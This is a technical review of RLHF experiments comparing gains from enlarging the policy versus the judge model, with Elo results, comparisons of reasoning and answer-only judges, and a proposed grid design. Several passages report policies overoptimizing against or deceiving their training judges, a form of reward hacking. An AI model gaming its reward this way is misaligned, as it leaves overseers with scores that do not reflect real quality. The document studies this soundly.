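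The researchers also tried to reward consistency. If a judge was usually right whichever story came first, each correct verdict earned 2 points instead of 1. This bonus had no effect, because it cancels out when GRPO standardises the rewards within a group. If $a_i$ is the basic reward (1 or 0), $\bar a$ its average and $s$ its standard deviation, then:

$$\frac{2a_i - 2\bar a}{2s} = \frac{a_i - \bar a}{s}$$

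The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each step, a policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared the two stories in both orders, and the training program discarded the pair if the verdicts conflicted. The policy then trained on the remaining pairs with online DPO. Because the judge only picked a winner, the reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied does not apply directly.

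Discarding conflicting verdicts makes the remaining labels more accurate. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time in each order and its errors are independent. It is right both times for 64% of pairs and wrong both times for 4%, so the policy trains on 68% of the pairs, and 94% of those labels are correct. Real judges often repeat an error when the order changes, which reduces the benefit, but static accuracy on single comparisons can differ a good deal from the accuracy of the labels the policy trains on.

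### The rating scale

Every 10 steps, the researchers saved the policy's stories for a fixed set of prompts. The gold judge compared stories from different runs and different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If two snapshots of a policy have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the first should win with probability:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

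A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. Only differences between ratings in the same set are meaningful. The main runs lasted about 460 steps and produced about 47 snapshots each. The researchers summarised each run by averaging its five highest gold ratings.

### Doubling the policy and doubling the judge

Four policy sizes and five judge sizes make 20 possible pairs. With each type of judge, Raychev and colleagues tested the eight pairs in which the policy, the judge or both have 4 billion parameters. The numbers below are the averages for four of the runs with answer-only judges.

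| Policy | 0.6B judge | 1.7B judge | 4B judge | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6B | – | – | tested | – | – |
| 1.7B | – | – | tested | – | – |
| 4B | tested | tested | 1467 | 1513 | 1630 |
| 8B | – | – | 1645 | – | – |

Compared with the pair in the centre, doubling the policy's size added 178 Elo points, while doubling the judge's size added 46. By the Elo formula, the 8-billion-parameter policy would beat the original policy in 74% of comparisons, and the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge would beat the original in 57%. Making the judge 3.5 times larger added 163 points, almost as much as doubling the policy's size.

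The 178 points include any lead the larger policy had before training, so they do not show that it learned more from its judge. All the runs in the 4B row started from the same policy, so the 46 and 163 points come from training alone.

The runs may also have been too short to show the full value of a larger judge. Each of the four runs with numbers in the table reached its highest rating between steps 420 and 460, close to the end. If Gao and colleagues' law for RL applies here, longer training would have increased the larger judges' lead.

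The gains from enlarging the judge were also uneven. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters added 46 points, and going from 8 to 14 billion, less than a doubling, added another 117. The true trend could be uneven, but each pair had only one run, so the run with the 8-billion-parameter judge may also have scored low by chance. If so, 46 points understates the usual benefit of doubling the judge.

The two best pairs took about the same amount of compute to train. By the rule of thumb used earlier for production models, the policy takes about ten operations per parameter for each token of a story, and the judge takes about four because it reads every story twice. The 8-billion-parameter policy with the 4-billion-parameter judge takes 80 + 16 = 96 billion operations per token, and the 4-billion-parameter policy with the 14-billion-parameter judge takes 40 + 56 = 96 billion. This ignores the prompts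 and the discarded pairs. The two best pairs' ratings were only 15 points apart, so the higher-rated pair would be expected to win about 52% of comparisons. After training, the smaller policy takes half as much compute to serve.

With reasoning judges, the order reversed, and doubling the judge's size helped more than doubling the policy's. When both had 4 billion parameters, the average was about 1326. Doubling the policy to 8 billion raised it by about 76 points, to 1402, while doubling the judge instead raised it by about 162, to 1488. But a larger reasoning judge was not always better, as the 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 1437, below the 8-billion-parameter one.

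### The fitted gain per doubling

Raychev and colleagues also summarised all 16 runs with a formula:

$$\text{rating} = b_0 + b_P \log_2 N + b_J \log_2 J$$

Here $N$ is the policy's size and $J$ is the judge's size. Each doubling of $N$ adds $b_P$ points, and each doubling of $J$ adds $b_J$. The coefficients differ between the two types of judge.

| Judge type | Points per policy doubling | Points per judge doubling |
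|---|---:|---:|
| Answer-only | 176 | 136 |
| Reasoning | 119 | 116 |

For answer-only judges, the fitted gain from doubling the judge's size is three times the 46 points observed between 4 and 8 billion parameters. From 4 to 14 billion, the observed gain was about 90 points per doubling. The fitted gain is higher because it includes judges below 4 billion parameters, where the gains were apparently steeper. Enlarging a judge may therefore help most while it is smaller than its policy, though the gains continued beyond that point.

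The formula explains 95.2% of the variation in the average ratings, but this is less convincing than it sounds because the formula fits three coefficients to eight runs for each type of judge, and the researchers did not check its predictions on new runs. Its typical error is 51 points, more than the observed gain from doubling the answer-only judge. If the errors are independent, the 40-point difference between 176 and 136 has a standard error of 20 to 30 points, so it could be due to chance. The researchers call the fits descriptive and do not claim that another doubling would add the same amount.

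The cross also doesn't show whether a larger policy benefits more or less from a larger judge. It might benefit more because its mistakes are harder to detect, or less because it has less room to improve. The formula adds the gains from enlarging each model, which gives a predicted rating of about 1808 for an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge. The runs can't test whether the gains add up this way, because none used a policy and a judge that were both larger than 4 billion parameters.

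### The largest policy peaked first under a reasoning judge

With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smaller policies peaked near the end of the recorded period. The largest policy still had the highest peak of the four.

The 4-billion-parameter policy's decline was overoptimization by the gold judge's standard. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the judge that trained it rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. These come from separate sets of ratings, so only the changes are meaningful. The 8-billion-parameter policy declined earlier, which would fit the claim that larger policies exploit a judge's flaws sooner, but there is little other evidence for that claim.

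However, policy size cannot fully explain the early decline. When the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with an answer-only judge of the same size, its gold rating peaked at step 450, so it declined early only with the reasoning judge. If a larger policy does exploit a judge sooner, this may depend on the judge having flaws that the larger policy is better at finding.

The number of steps is also a poor measure of how far each policy had moved. If the largest policy changed more at each step, it could have peaked at about the same KL distance as the others. Raychev and colleagues plotted their ratings against saved KL values, but they could not fully reconstruct how those values had been processed and draw no quantitative conclusions from them.

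Each size had only one run, so chance could also explain the order of the peaks. If the four peaks came in random order, the 8-billion-parameter policy would be first and the 4-billion-parameter policy second one time in 12. In another study, timing varied widely between repeated runs. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using answer-only judges and two to four runs for each pair. One pair had four runs. The policy passed a fixed threshold for fooling its judge at steps 51, 88 and 90 in three of them, and had not passed it by step 150 in the fourth. Wang found that larger judges were fooled less deeply within a model family, but found no consistent sign that the larger policy fooled its judge sooner.

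### Less accurate judges trained better policies

At every size, the reasoning judges had higher static accuracy on the gold judge's labels than the answer-only judges did. But in seven of the eight size pairs, training with the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher gold rating. The table shows the answer-only judge's lead in the average of the five highest ratings.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only judge | 95% interval |
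|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6B | 4B | −19 | −59 to 25 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 94 | 48 to 134 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 24 | −2 to 65 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 159 | 133 to 214 |
| 4B | 4B | 141 | 93 to 189 |
| 4B | 8B | 25 | −18 to 88 |
| 4B | 14B | 193 | 134 to 257 |
| 8B | 4B | 243 | 189 to 343 |

The answer-only runs led the runs with reasoning judges by an average of 107 points, which corresponds to winning about 65% of comparisons. They also lost less between their peak and final snapshots, an average of 60 points compared with 130. The lead was largest for the largest policy and slightly negative for the smallest, so a study limited to small policies could have ranked the two types of judge differently.

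The comparison with untrained judges suggests that reasoning itself was not the problem. Before any fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained the better policy, with a peak gold rating of 542 compared with 476 for the answer-only judge. Fine-tuning reversed the order, raising the reasoning judge's result to 803 and the answer-only judge's to 961. Because the researchers changed the training method along with the format, they describe the study as a comparison of two complete recipes.

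More training also did not always make a reasoning judge better for training a policy. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter judge every 50 steps and used each version to train a policy on 40,000 prompts. Between steps 250 and 300, the judge's static accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the version from step 250 produced the better policy. The judge may have started to rely on patterns that were useful for judging human-written stories but not the policy's. The difference could also be due to chance, since each version trained only one policy. A developer could still save several versions of a judge and try each in a short policy run.

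Raychev and colleagues use the DPO loss to show why the number of errors is not enough to predict the result. Let $\Delta$ measure how much training has raised the log probability of the better story relative to the worse one. If $\ell_{+}$ is the loss with the correct label and $\ell_{-}$ the loss with the wrong one, then:

$$\nabla\ell_{-} - \nabla\ell_{+} = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

Here $\nabla$ denotes the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and $\beta$ is DPO's regularization coefficient. How much a wrong verdict changes the update depends on the pair. The error does little harm if the two stories are nearly the same, because the gradients of their log probabilities mostly cancel, but it can do much more if they differ greatly. Errors on many pairs can also push the policy in the same direction, such as toward one kind of ending, or in different directions that partly cancel.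 Two equally accurate judges can therefore train very different policies. The researchers did not measure these effects, so they cannot say whether the effects caused the answer-only judges' lead.

### How reliable the ratings are

The 95% intervals in the table show how much the leads would change with a different selection of the gold judge's comparisons, but not how much they would change if the researchers trained the policies again. Each pair of sizes had only one run with each type of judge, and ratings could change a lot within a run. Between steps 450 and 460, for example, the gold rating of the policy with the untrained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose from 414 to 542, while the rating of the policy with the trained judge fell from 577 to 502. Both changes are larger than the 46 points from doubling the size of the answer-only judge.

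Averaging the five best snapshots reduces this noise but also favours runs whose ratings fluctuate more, because it counts only their luckiest snapshots. The gold judge both selected and rated these snapshots, so its particular preferences may have raised their ratings.

Raychev and colleagues checked two of the comparisons with a second judge, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. It compared pairs of stories from the best snapshots of 4-billion-parameter policies, one trained by an answer-only judge and the other by a reasoning judge. Stories from the answer-only runs won in 42 of 80 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%). They won 17 of 40 with 4-billion-parameter training judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter ones.

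The researchers call this result inconclusive about which type of judge trained the better policies, but it suggests a much smaller difference than the gold ratings do. Based on the gold ratings of the same snapshots, the answer-only runs should have won about 69% of the comparisons at 4 billion parameters and 82% at 14 billion, or roughly 60 of the 80 overall. Much of the answer-only judges' advantage may therefore be specific to the gold judge, although the second judge also used different instructions and saw each pair in only one order. The check is also not fully independent, because all the judges and policies came from the Qwen3 family.

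Policies with high ratings could also lack variety. When both models had 4 billion parameters and the judge was answer-only, 94% of the stories from the best snapshot began with the same line. The gold judge was given only two stories for one prompt at a time, so its ratings could not reflect this repetition, which would be obvious to a person who read 20 of the stories. Reasoning judges also led to repetitive writing, but with a lower rate of repeated lines.

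### Why two studies ranked reasoning judges differently

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) had ranked reasoning judges first in the experiment where policies learned to deceive the gold judge. The two studies differ in many ways.

| | Raychev and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Short stories | General instructions |
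| Gold judge | Qwen3-32B, answer-only | gpt-oss-120b, reasoning |
| Training of reasoning judges | GRPO on verdicts | Imitation of the gold judge's reasoning, then GRPO |
| Feedback to the policy | Winner of a pair | Mostly a score from 0 to 9 |
| Policy training | Online DPO | GRPO |
| Length of policy training | About 460 steps | Up to 1,200 steps |

The best-supported explanation for part of the conflict is how the reasoning judges were trained, because Liu and colleagues' judges lost their advantage without the imitation stage. Raychev and colleagues had no gold reasoning to imitate, because their gold judge gave only verdicts. They did train a 4-billion-parameter judge to imitate reasoning from the original Qwen3-32B, but it reached a static accuracy of only 64.7%, compared with 83.2% after GRPO, and they chose GRPO for the main experiment.

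*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team and two Chinese universities, gives some support to the idea that rewarding only the verdict is the problem. It reports that training judges this way made their reasons agree less with people's reasons. When the researchers also rewarded judges for agreeing with people's reasons, policies trained with these judges improved by 7% in creative writing. Human readers still need to check this improvement, because the researchers measured it on Arena-Hard-V2, the benchmark on which Liu and colleagues' deceptive policies did so well. Raychev and colleagues did not try such a reward, so it is unknown whether it would have changed their ranking.

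The answer-only judges may have held up so much better in the story experiment because training was shorter. The quality of the reasoning judges does not explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' policies wrote at least 1,024 responses per step for up to 1,200 steps, while Raychev and colleagues' wrote 384 stories per step for about 460 steps, a difference of roughly sevenfold or more in total responses. Under Liu and colleagues' answer-only judges, the gold scores rose before they fell, so the story runs may have ended before a similar decline.

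A test of DPO's regularization is consistent with this. Lowering $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point, and when Raychev and colleagues lowered it from 0.1 to 0.002 with an answer-only judge, the highest gold rating rose from about 378 to 1122. More movement was therefore still helping, and the main runs, which used 0.02, may have been well short of the point where the judge's errors outweigh its guidance. The researchers trained some policies past 460 steps but did not place the later snapshots on the common rating scale, so this explanation remains untested.

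In both studies, the judges that did best used the same format as the gold judge. Reasoning judges did best in Liu and colleagues' study, where the gold judge reasoned, and answer-only judges did best in Raychev and colleagues' study, where it answered directly. Judges of the same format might share more preferences, particularly about unfamiliar responses. A policy trained by one would then score higher with the other, whether or not its writing had improved. No experiment has tested this by repeating either study with a gold judge of the other format.

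Pairwise feedback alone cannot explain the reversal, because Liu and colleagues also tried pairwise judges and the reasoning version still did better. The subject matter is a more plausible cause. Fein and colleagues' judges of human-written stories were 72% accurate when they reasoned before answering, while the best judges that did not reason were 78% accurate. However, the reasoning judges had been trained to imitate another model's explanations, and Raychev and colleagues' GRPO-trained reasoning judges were more accurate than their answer-only ones. Reasoning therefore does not always make a judge of stories less accurate, but the two studies used different tasks, and neither tested whether the task changes which kind of judge works better for training a policy.

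Raychev and colleagues suggest a more specific way the gold judge could have favoured the answer-only runs. Fine-tuning on human-written stories may affect a judge less when it reads the unfamiliar stories of a heavily trained policy. The gold judge and the answer-only judges could then both revert to the preferences they had before fine-tuning, which might be similar because the models belong to the same family. They propose testing this by comparing the gold judge with the original Qwen3-32B on human-written stories and on stories from early and late in policy training. If the two agreed more on the late stories, that would support the hypothesis but would not establish whether readers thought those stories were worse.

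## Designing an experiment that separates the two sizes

The creative-writing runs did not show whether a larger judge helps a larger policy more than a smaller one. That would be a statistical interaction, meaning that the benefit of enlarging one model depends on the size of the other. Few RLHF studies could have measured one. The table compares their designs with an early Anthropic study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained dialogue assistants of seven sizes.

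| Study | Size varied | Size held fixed | Grader | Interaction measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, matched runs | Both together, 13M–52B | Neither | Reward models trained on separate data | No |
| Bai and colleagues, fixed-judge runs | Policy, 13M–52B | Judge, 52B | Reward models trained on separate data | No |
| Gao and colleagues, judge runs | Judge, 3M–3B | Policy, 1.2B | 6B gold judge | No |
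| Gao and colleagues, policy runs | Policy, 1.2B and 6B | Judge, 12M and then 3B | 6B gold judge | Yes, but not reported |
| *TinyGSM* | Both, in every pairing, 125M–1.3B | Neither | Known answers | Yes, for best-of-n |
| Hou and colleagues, judge runs | Judge, 9B and 32B | Policy, 9B | Benchmarks | No |
| Hou and colleagues, policy runs | Policy, 9B–200B | Judge, 32B and then 200B | Benchmarks | Yes, but not reported |
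| Wang and colleagues | Judge, 7B–72B | Policy, 7B | ArenaHard and benchmarks | No |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Judge, 1.7B–14B | Each of three policies | gpt-oss-120b | No, the policies also differed in family |
| Raychev and colleagues | Policy, 0.6B–8B, or judge, 0.6B–14B | The other model, 4B | 32B gold judge | No |

### Three layouts

The simplest design enlarges both models together. Bai and colleagues did this in one set of runs, training each policy against a reward model of its own size. If a larger pair does better, the improvement could come from the policy, the reward model or the combination. In a second set, they trained all seven policies against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Comparing the two sets at the same policy size isolates the effect of the reward model's size, and the policies with smaller, matched reward models eventually did worse. But the researchers stopped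 some runs early because training had become unstable, which happened more with small models.

Even together, the two sets cannot show an interaction between policy size and judge size. That requires training each of two policy sizes against the same two judge sizes, and any two of these policies shared only the 52-billion-parameter judge. The paper's 7 × 7 evaluations per set do not supply the missing combinations, because the second seven are the models that graded the policies, not the judges that trained them.

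Researchers still enlarge the policy and the reward model together when they are studying something else. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a training method and tests it on policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, each with a proxy judge of the same size. It uses one gold judge for the smaller policies and another for the larger ones, so that the gold judge is always stronger than the proxy. This is reasonable for comparing methods at one size, but in a comparison across sizes, the policy, the proxy judge and the gold judge would all change at once.

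A one-at-a-time design varies the size of one model and holds the other fixed. Raychev and colleagues varied each model in turn, so their runs form a cross when plotted by policy size and reward model size.

A full grid, or full factorial design, trains every policy size against every reward model size. It needs more runs than a cross, but it measures the effect of each model's size at every size of the other.

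### What a one-at-a-time design misses

Suppose that four pairs finish training with these invented gold scores:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge | Effect of the judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small policy | 50 | 57 | +7 |
| Large policy | 58 | 70 | +12 |
| Effect of the policy | +8 | +13 | |

The stronger judge adds 7 points for the small policy and 12 for the large one. The interaction is the difference:

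$$I = (70 - 58) - (57 - 50) = 5$$

Starting from the policy gives the same answer, since 13 − 8 is also 5.

A study that upgrades either the small policy or the weak judge, but never both, would not train the pair that scores 70. Adding the two separate gains would give a prediction of 50 + 8 + 7 = 65, which is 5 points too low. That error can change a decision. A developer who needs at least 9 points from each upgrade would reject both, because alone they add 8 and 7, even though together they add 20, more than the 18 required.

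The interaction does not affect which upgrade is better here. As a first upgrade, the larger policy gives a score of 58 and the stronger judge gives 57. As a second upgrade, the larger policy adds 13 points and the stronger judge adds 12. Comparing the two mixed pairs is enough to rank the upgrades when each model has only two sizes, but with three or more, the better upgrade can change from one step to the next.

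*TinyGSM* reports results for a grid of policy and judge sizes, although it used the judges to select answers, not to train the policies. Replacing the smallest judge with the largest raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points for the smallest policy and 9.8 for the largest, an interaction of 2.6 points. But the middle policy gained the most, 10.4 points, so the benefit did not rise steadily with policy size.

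Whether the two upgrades interact also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose that either upgrade alone raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, and that both together raise it to 95%. In percentage points, the interaction is −5. On a scale of proportional cuts in errors, there is no interaction, because each upgrade halves the error rate whatever the size of the other model. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

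### Equal steps, equal KL distance or equal compute

Gao and colleagues' larger policy covered less KL distance than the smaller one in the same number of steps. An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead. Suppose two policies follow the same gold curve, the RL law with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.30$, but $d$, the square root of the KL distance, grows three quarters as fast for the large policy as for the small one.

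At the step where the small policy reaches $d = 8$, it has gained 3.0 points and the large policy has gained 2.8. When the small policy reaches $d = 20$, its gain has fallen to 2.0, while the large policy is at $d = 15$ and its gain is still 2.8. A comparison at equal steps therefore favours the small policy early and the large policy late, even though the two have the same gain at equal KL distance.

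Bai and colleagues similarly found in real runs that reward rose roughly in proportion to $d$ early in training. When they used the same reward models to train and grade every policy, the lines for different policy sizes were roughly parallel. If the lines are truly parallel, a large policy's early lead comes entirely from its higher starting reward.

Equal KL distance is not a neutral standard either, because two policies at the same distance may have been optimized against the reward model to different degrees. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy add KL distance without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

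Compute is the more practical standard for a developer with a fixed budget, but pairs with the same total number of parameters can use different amounts of compute. Raychev and colleagues compare pairs that total 12 billion parameters. By the count used earlier for their runs, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge takes 96 billion operations per token, while the reverse pairing takes 72 billion. With equal compute, the pair with the larger judge could train on a third more tokens.

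### Gain, best score or final score

Subtracting each policy's starting score can reverse the effect of policy size. Suppose the small policy in the invented grid started at 40 and the large one at 50. With the weak judge, the small policy gained 10 points and the large one 8. With the strong judge, the small policy gained 17 and the large one 20. A researcher who used only the weak judge would report that larger policies gain less from training, and one who used only the strong judge would report the opposite. The interaction is still 5 points, because each policy's starting score is the same with both judges and cancels out.

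The choice of checkpoint can also reverse the conclusion. In this second invented example, both policies train against the same flawed judge, and the table shows their gold scores.

| Training step | Small policy | Large policy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40 | 50 |
| 100 | 48 | 62 |
| 200 | 54 | 66 |
| 300 | 58 | 60 |
| 400 | 60 | 52 |

The large policy leads 66 to 60 at its peak but trails 52 to 60 at the end of training. It is therefore better for a developer who can recognise the peak and stop there, but worse for one who trains for a fixed 400 steps. A study should report both the peak and final scores, along with the step and KL distance at which each policy peaked.

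Researchers need a grader to find the peak. If they use the same grader to choose a checkpoint and to report its score, they should use a different set of prompts for each step.

### What the judge learned from

Nearly all of Bai and colleagues' preference data came from responses by 52-billion-parameter models. Their small policies wrote responses unlike those in the reward models' training data, so reducing the policy's size also increased this mismatch. The researchers were surprised that policies more than fifty times smaller improved at all. If a small policy does poorly in such a design, the cause could be its size or the mismatch between its responses and the reward model's training data.

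Training a separate reward model for each policy would ensure that it is trained on responses from the policy it scores, but the training data would then change with the policy. Training every reward model on a single dataset with equal numbers of responses from each policy size keeps the data fixed and still includes examples from every policy.

Judges also have to share a training recipe. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that a Llama 3.1 policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge, POLAR, scored 6.7% higher on average than one trained with a 72-billion-parameter judge, WorldPM. But POLAR was pretrained differently and compares each response with a reference answer, so the result is not evidence that smaller judges are better.

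Prompts can also leak between stages. *OR Else* (2026), which tests a policy optimization method, took its RL prompts from the same dataset as its reward model's training pairs, and warns that any overlap could inflate the reward scores. Raychev and colleagues used the same 1,000 records to validate their gold judge and the smaller judges and to evaluate the policies. Using separate prompts for each purpose would avoid both problems.

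### How many runs

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the final score when researchers repeat the same pair with different random seeds, and let $k$ be the number of runs per pair. If the runs are independent, the interaction combines the errors of four averages, so its standard error is:

$$\mathrm{SE}(I) = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

If $s$ is 3 points, the interaction estimate from a grid with one run per pair has a standard error of 6 points, too large to detect an interaction of 5 points. Six runs per pair would reduce the standard error to about 2.4 points. The effect of enlarging one model while keeping the other's size fixed is easier to measure, with a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/k}$ for $k$ runs per pair, or 1.7 points with six runs.

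Reward models also vary between training runs. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports results for reward models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each trained with four seeds. On one measure, the average rose from 0.661 at the smallest size to 0.682 at the next, with standard deviations of 0.016 and 0.024. If the variation is normally distributed, comparing a single run at each size would rank the smaller model higher almost a quarter of the time. Each repeat of the experiment should therefore retrain the reward model as well as the policy.

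### Who grades the result

Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate set of reward models on each half, one set for training policies and the other for scoring them. This can reveal errors that come from a particular sample of data, but not errors common to both halves, and the researchers warn that the two sets may fail in the same ways. They also describe a more rigorous but slower test, in which people compare the policy's responses from different points in training.

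Adding a grader from another model family is useful, but separate models can still share a weakness, as the policies that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 showed. The same grader also has to score every pair in the grid.

Researchers could limit human comparisons to the pairs of checkpoints that decide the question. If one policy truly wins 55% of comparisons, about 400 independent comparisons would be enough to put its expected win rate two standard errors above 50%. Researchers could also ask people to read several responses from one policy together, to catch repeated openings.

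### Why offline DPO cannot separate the sizes

In offline DPO, one network is both the policy and the reward model. The method starts from the best possible policy under the KL-penalised objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels when the loss compares two responses, so DPO can define the reward directly from the policy being trained:

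$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

DPO puts this implicit reward into the ordinary reward-model loss and trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons. Doubling the network's size therefore doubles the size of both the policy and the reward model. In the invented grid, such a method could produce only the scores of 50 and 70, and no analysis could determine how much of the 20-point difference came from the larger policy and how much from the larger reward model.

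In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied size in this setting by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each, they tried seven values of $\beta$ and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

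With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting points. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately and reached much higher KL distances at the same $\beta$. The largest was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after training on a quarter of the data.

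The smallest model's implicit reward also followed response length more closely. For each model, the researchers measured how much of the variation in $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ a linear fit on length explained. Length explained more of the variation for weaker models and for those that had moved less from the reference model. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features.

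These results do not necessarily contradict the claim that larger policies exploit a flawed reward more, because the larger policy was also a larger judge, and a more robust judge could have hidden any increase in exploitation. The overoptimization may also have a different cause. The loss constrains only the responses in the dataset, so many policies can fit the comparisons equally well. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, in which the first wins one comparison with the second and loses another. A policy that splits its probability between those two has the same loss as one that always writes the third, which no one has rated.

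Online DPO with a separate judge, as in the creative-writing study, lets researchers enlarge the judge without changing the policy. In offline DPO, they could vary the size of the model that labelled the comparisons, but that model would never score the responses the policy later learned to write.

### A protocol

A study could take policies and judges from one model family, each at about 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and train every policy against every judge, giving nine pairs. The judges would be answer-only reward models, so that the effect of size is not confused with the effect of reasoning. A gold judge would label one dataset of comparisons, with equal numbers of responses from the three starting policies, and every judge would train on all of it. The study would use separate prompts for training the judges, validating them, training the policies, choosing checkpoints and running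 the final evaluation.

The researchers could start with the four corners of the grid, which pair the smallest and largest reward models with the smallest and largest policies. Running each pair with six seeds would take 24 policy runs. For each seed, they would train a new reward model of each size and use it with both policies. Any random variation in a reward model's training that affects both policies equally then cancels out of the policy effect and the interaction. The researchers could use the spread between these runs to estimate how many seeds the full grid needs.

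Every saved checkpoint should record the training step, KL distance and total compute, so that the same runs can be compared on all three. By the earlier count for a judge that reads each response once, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 2-billion-parameter judge takes 84 billion operations per token, while a 2-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge takes 36 billion. To use the same compute, the second pair therefore needs 2.3 times as many steps as the first, and the smallest pair needs four times as many as the largest. The runs have to be long enough for these comparisons and for any decline to appear.

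Before training, the researchers would choose a main measure, such as the gold win rate of the best checkpoint within a fixed compute budget, with the final checkpoint as a second measure. A judge from another family and human readers would then compare the decisive pairs. These results would favour each side:

| Result | Position it favours |
|---|---|
| At equal compute, the 2B policy with the 8B judge beats the 8B policy with the 2B judge | Enlarge the judge first |
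| At equal compute, the 8B policy with the 2B judge wins | Enlarge the policy first |
| Under the 2B judge, larger policies peak at a smaller KL distance and have a wider gap between proxy and gold scores at the same KL distance | Larger policies exploit a flawed judge more |
| The peak and the gap stay about the same as the policy grows | Policy size has little effect on exploitation |
| The interaction is clearly positive | Enlarge both together |

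To measure the gap between the two scores, the researchers should convert both to win rates against the same reference responses, since different judges score on different scales. Testing intermediate sizes would show whether the result for combinations of the smallest and largest models also holds for smaller upgrades.

A positive interaction could mean that larger policies exploit weak judges, or that they can write good responses that only a strong judge would score highly. The gap between proxy and gold scores under the weak judge would help distinguish the two explanations. If the second grader or the human readers reversed the gold judge's order, the result would favour neither side.
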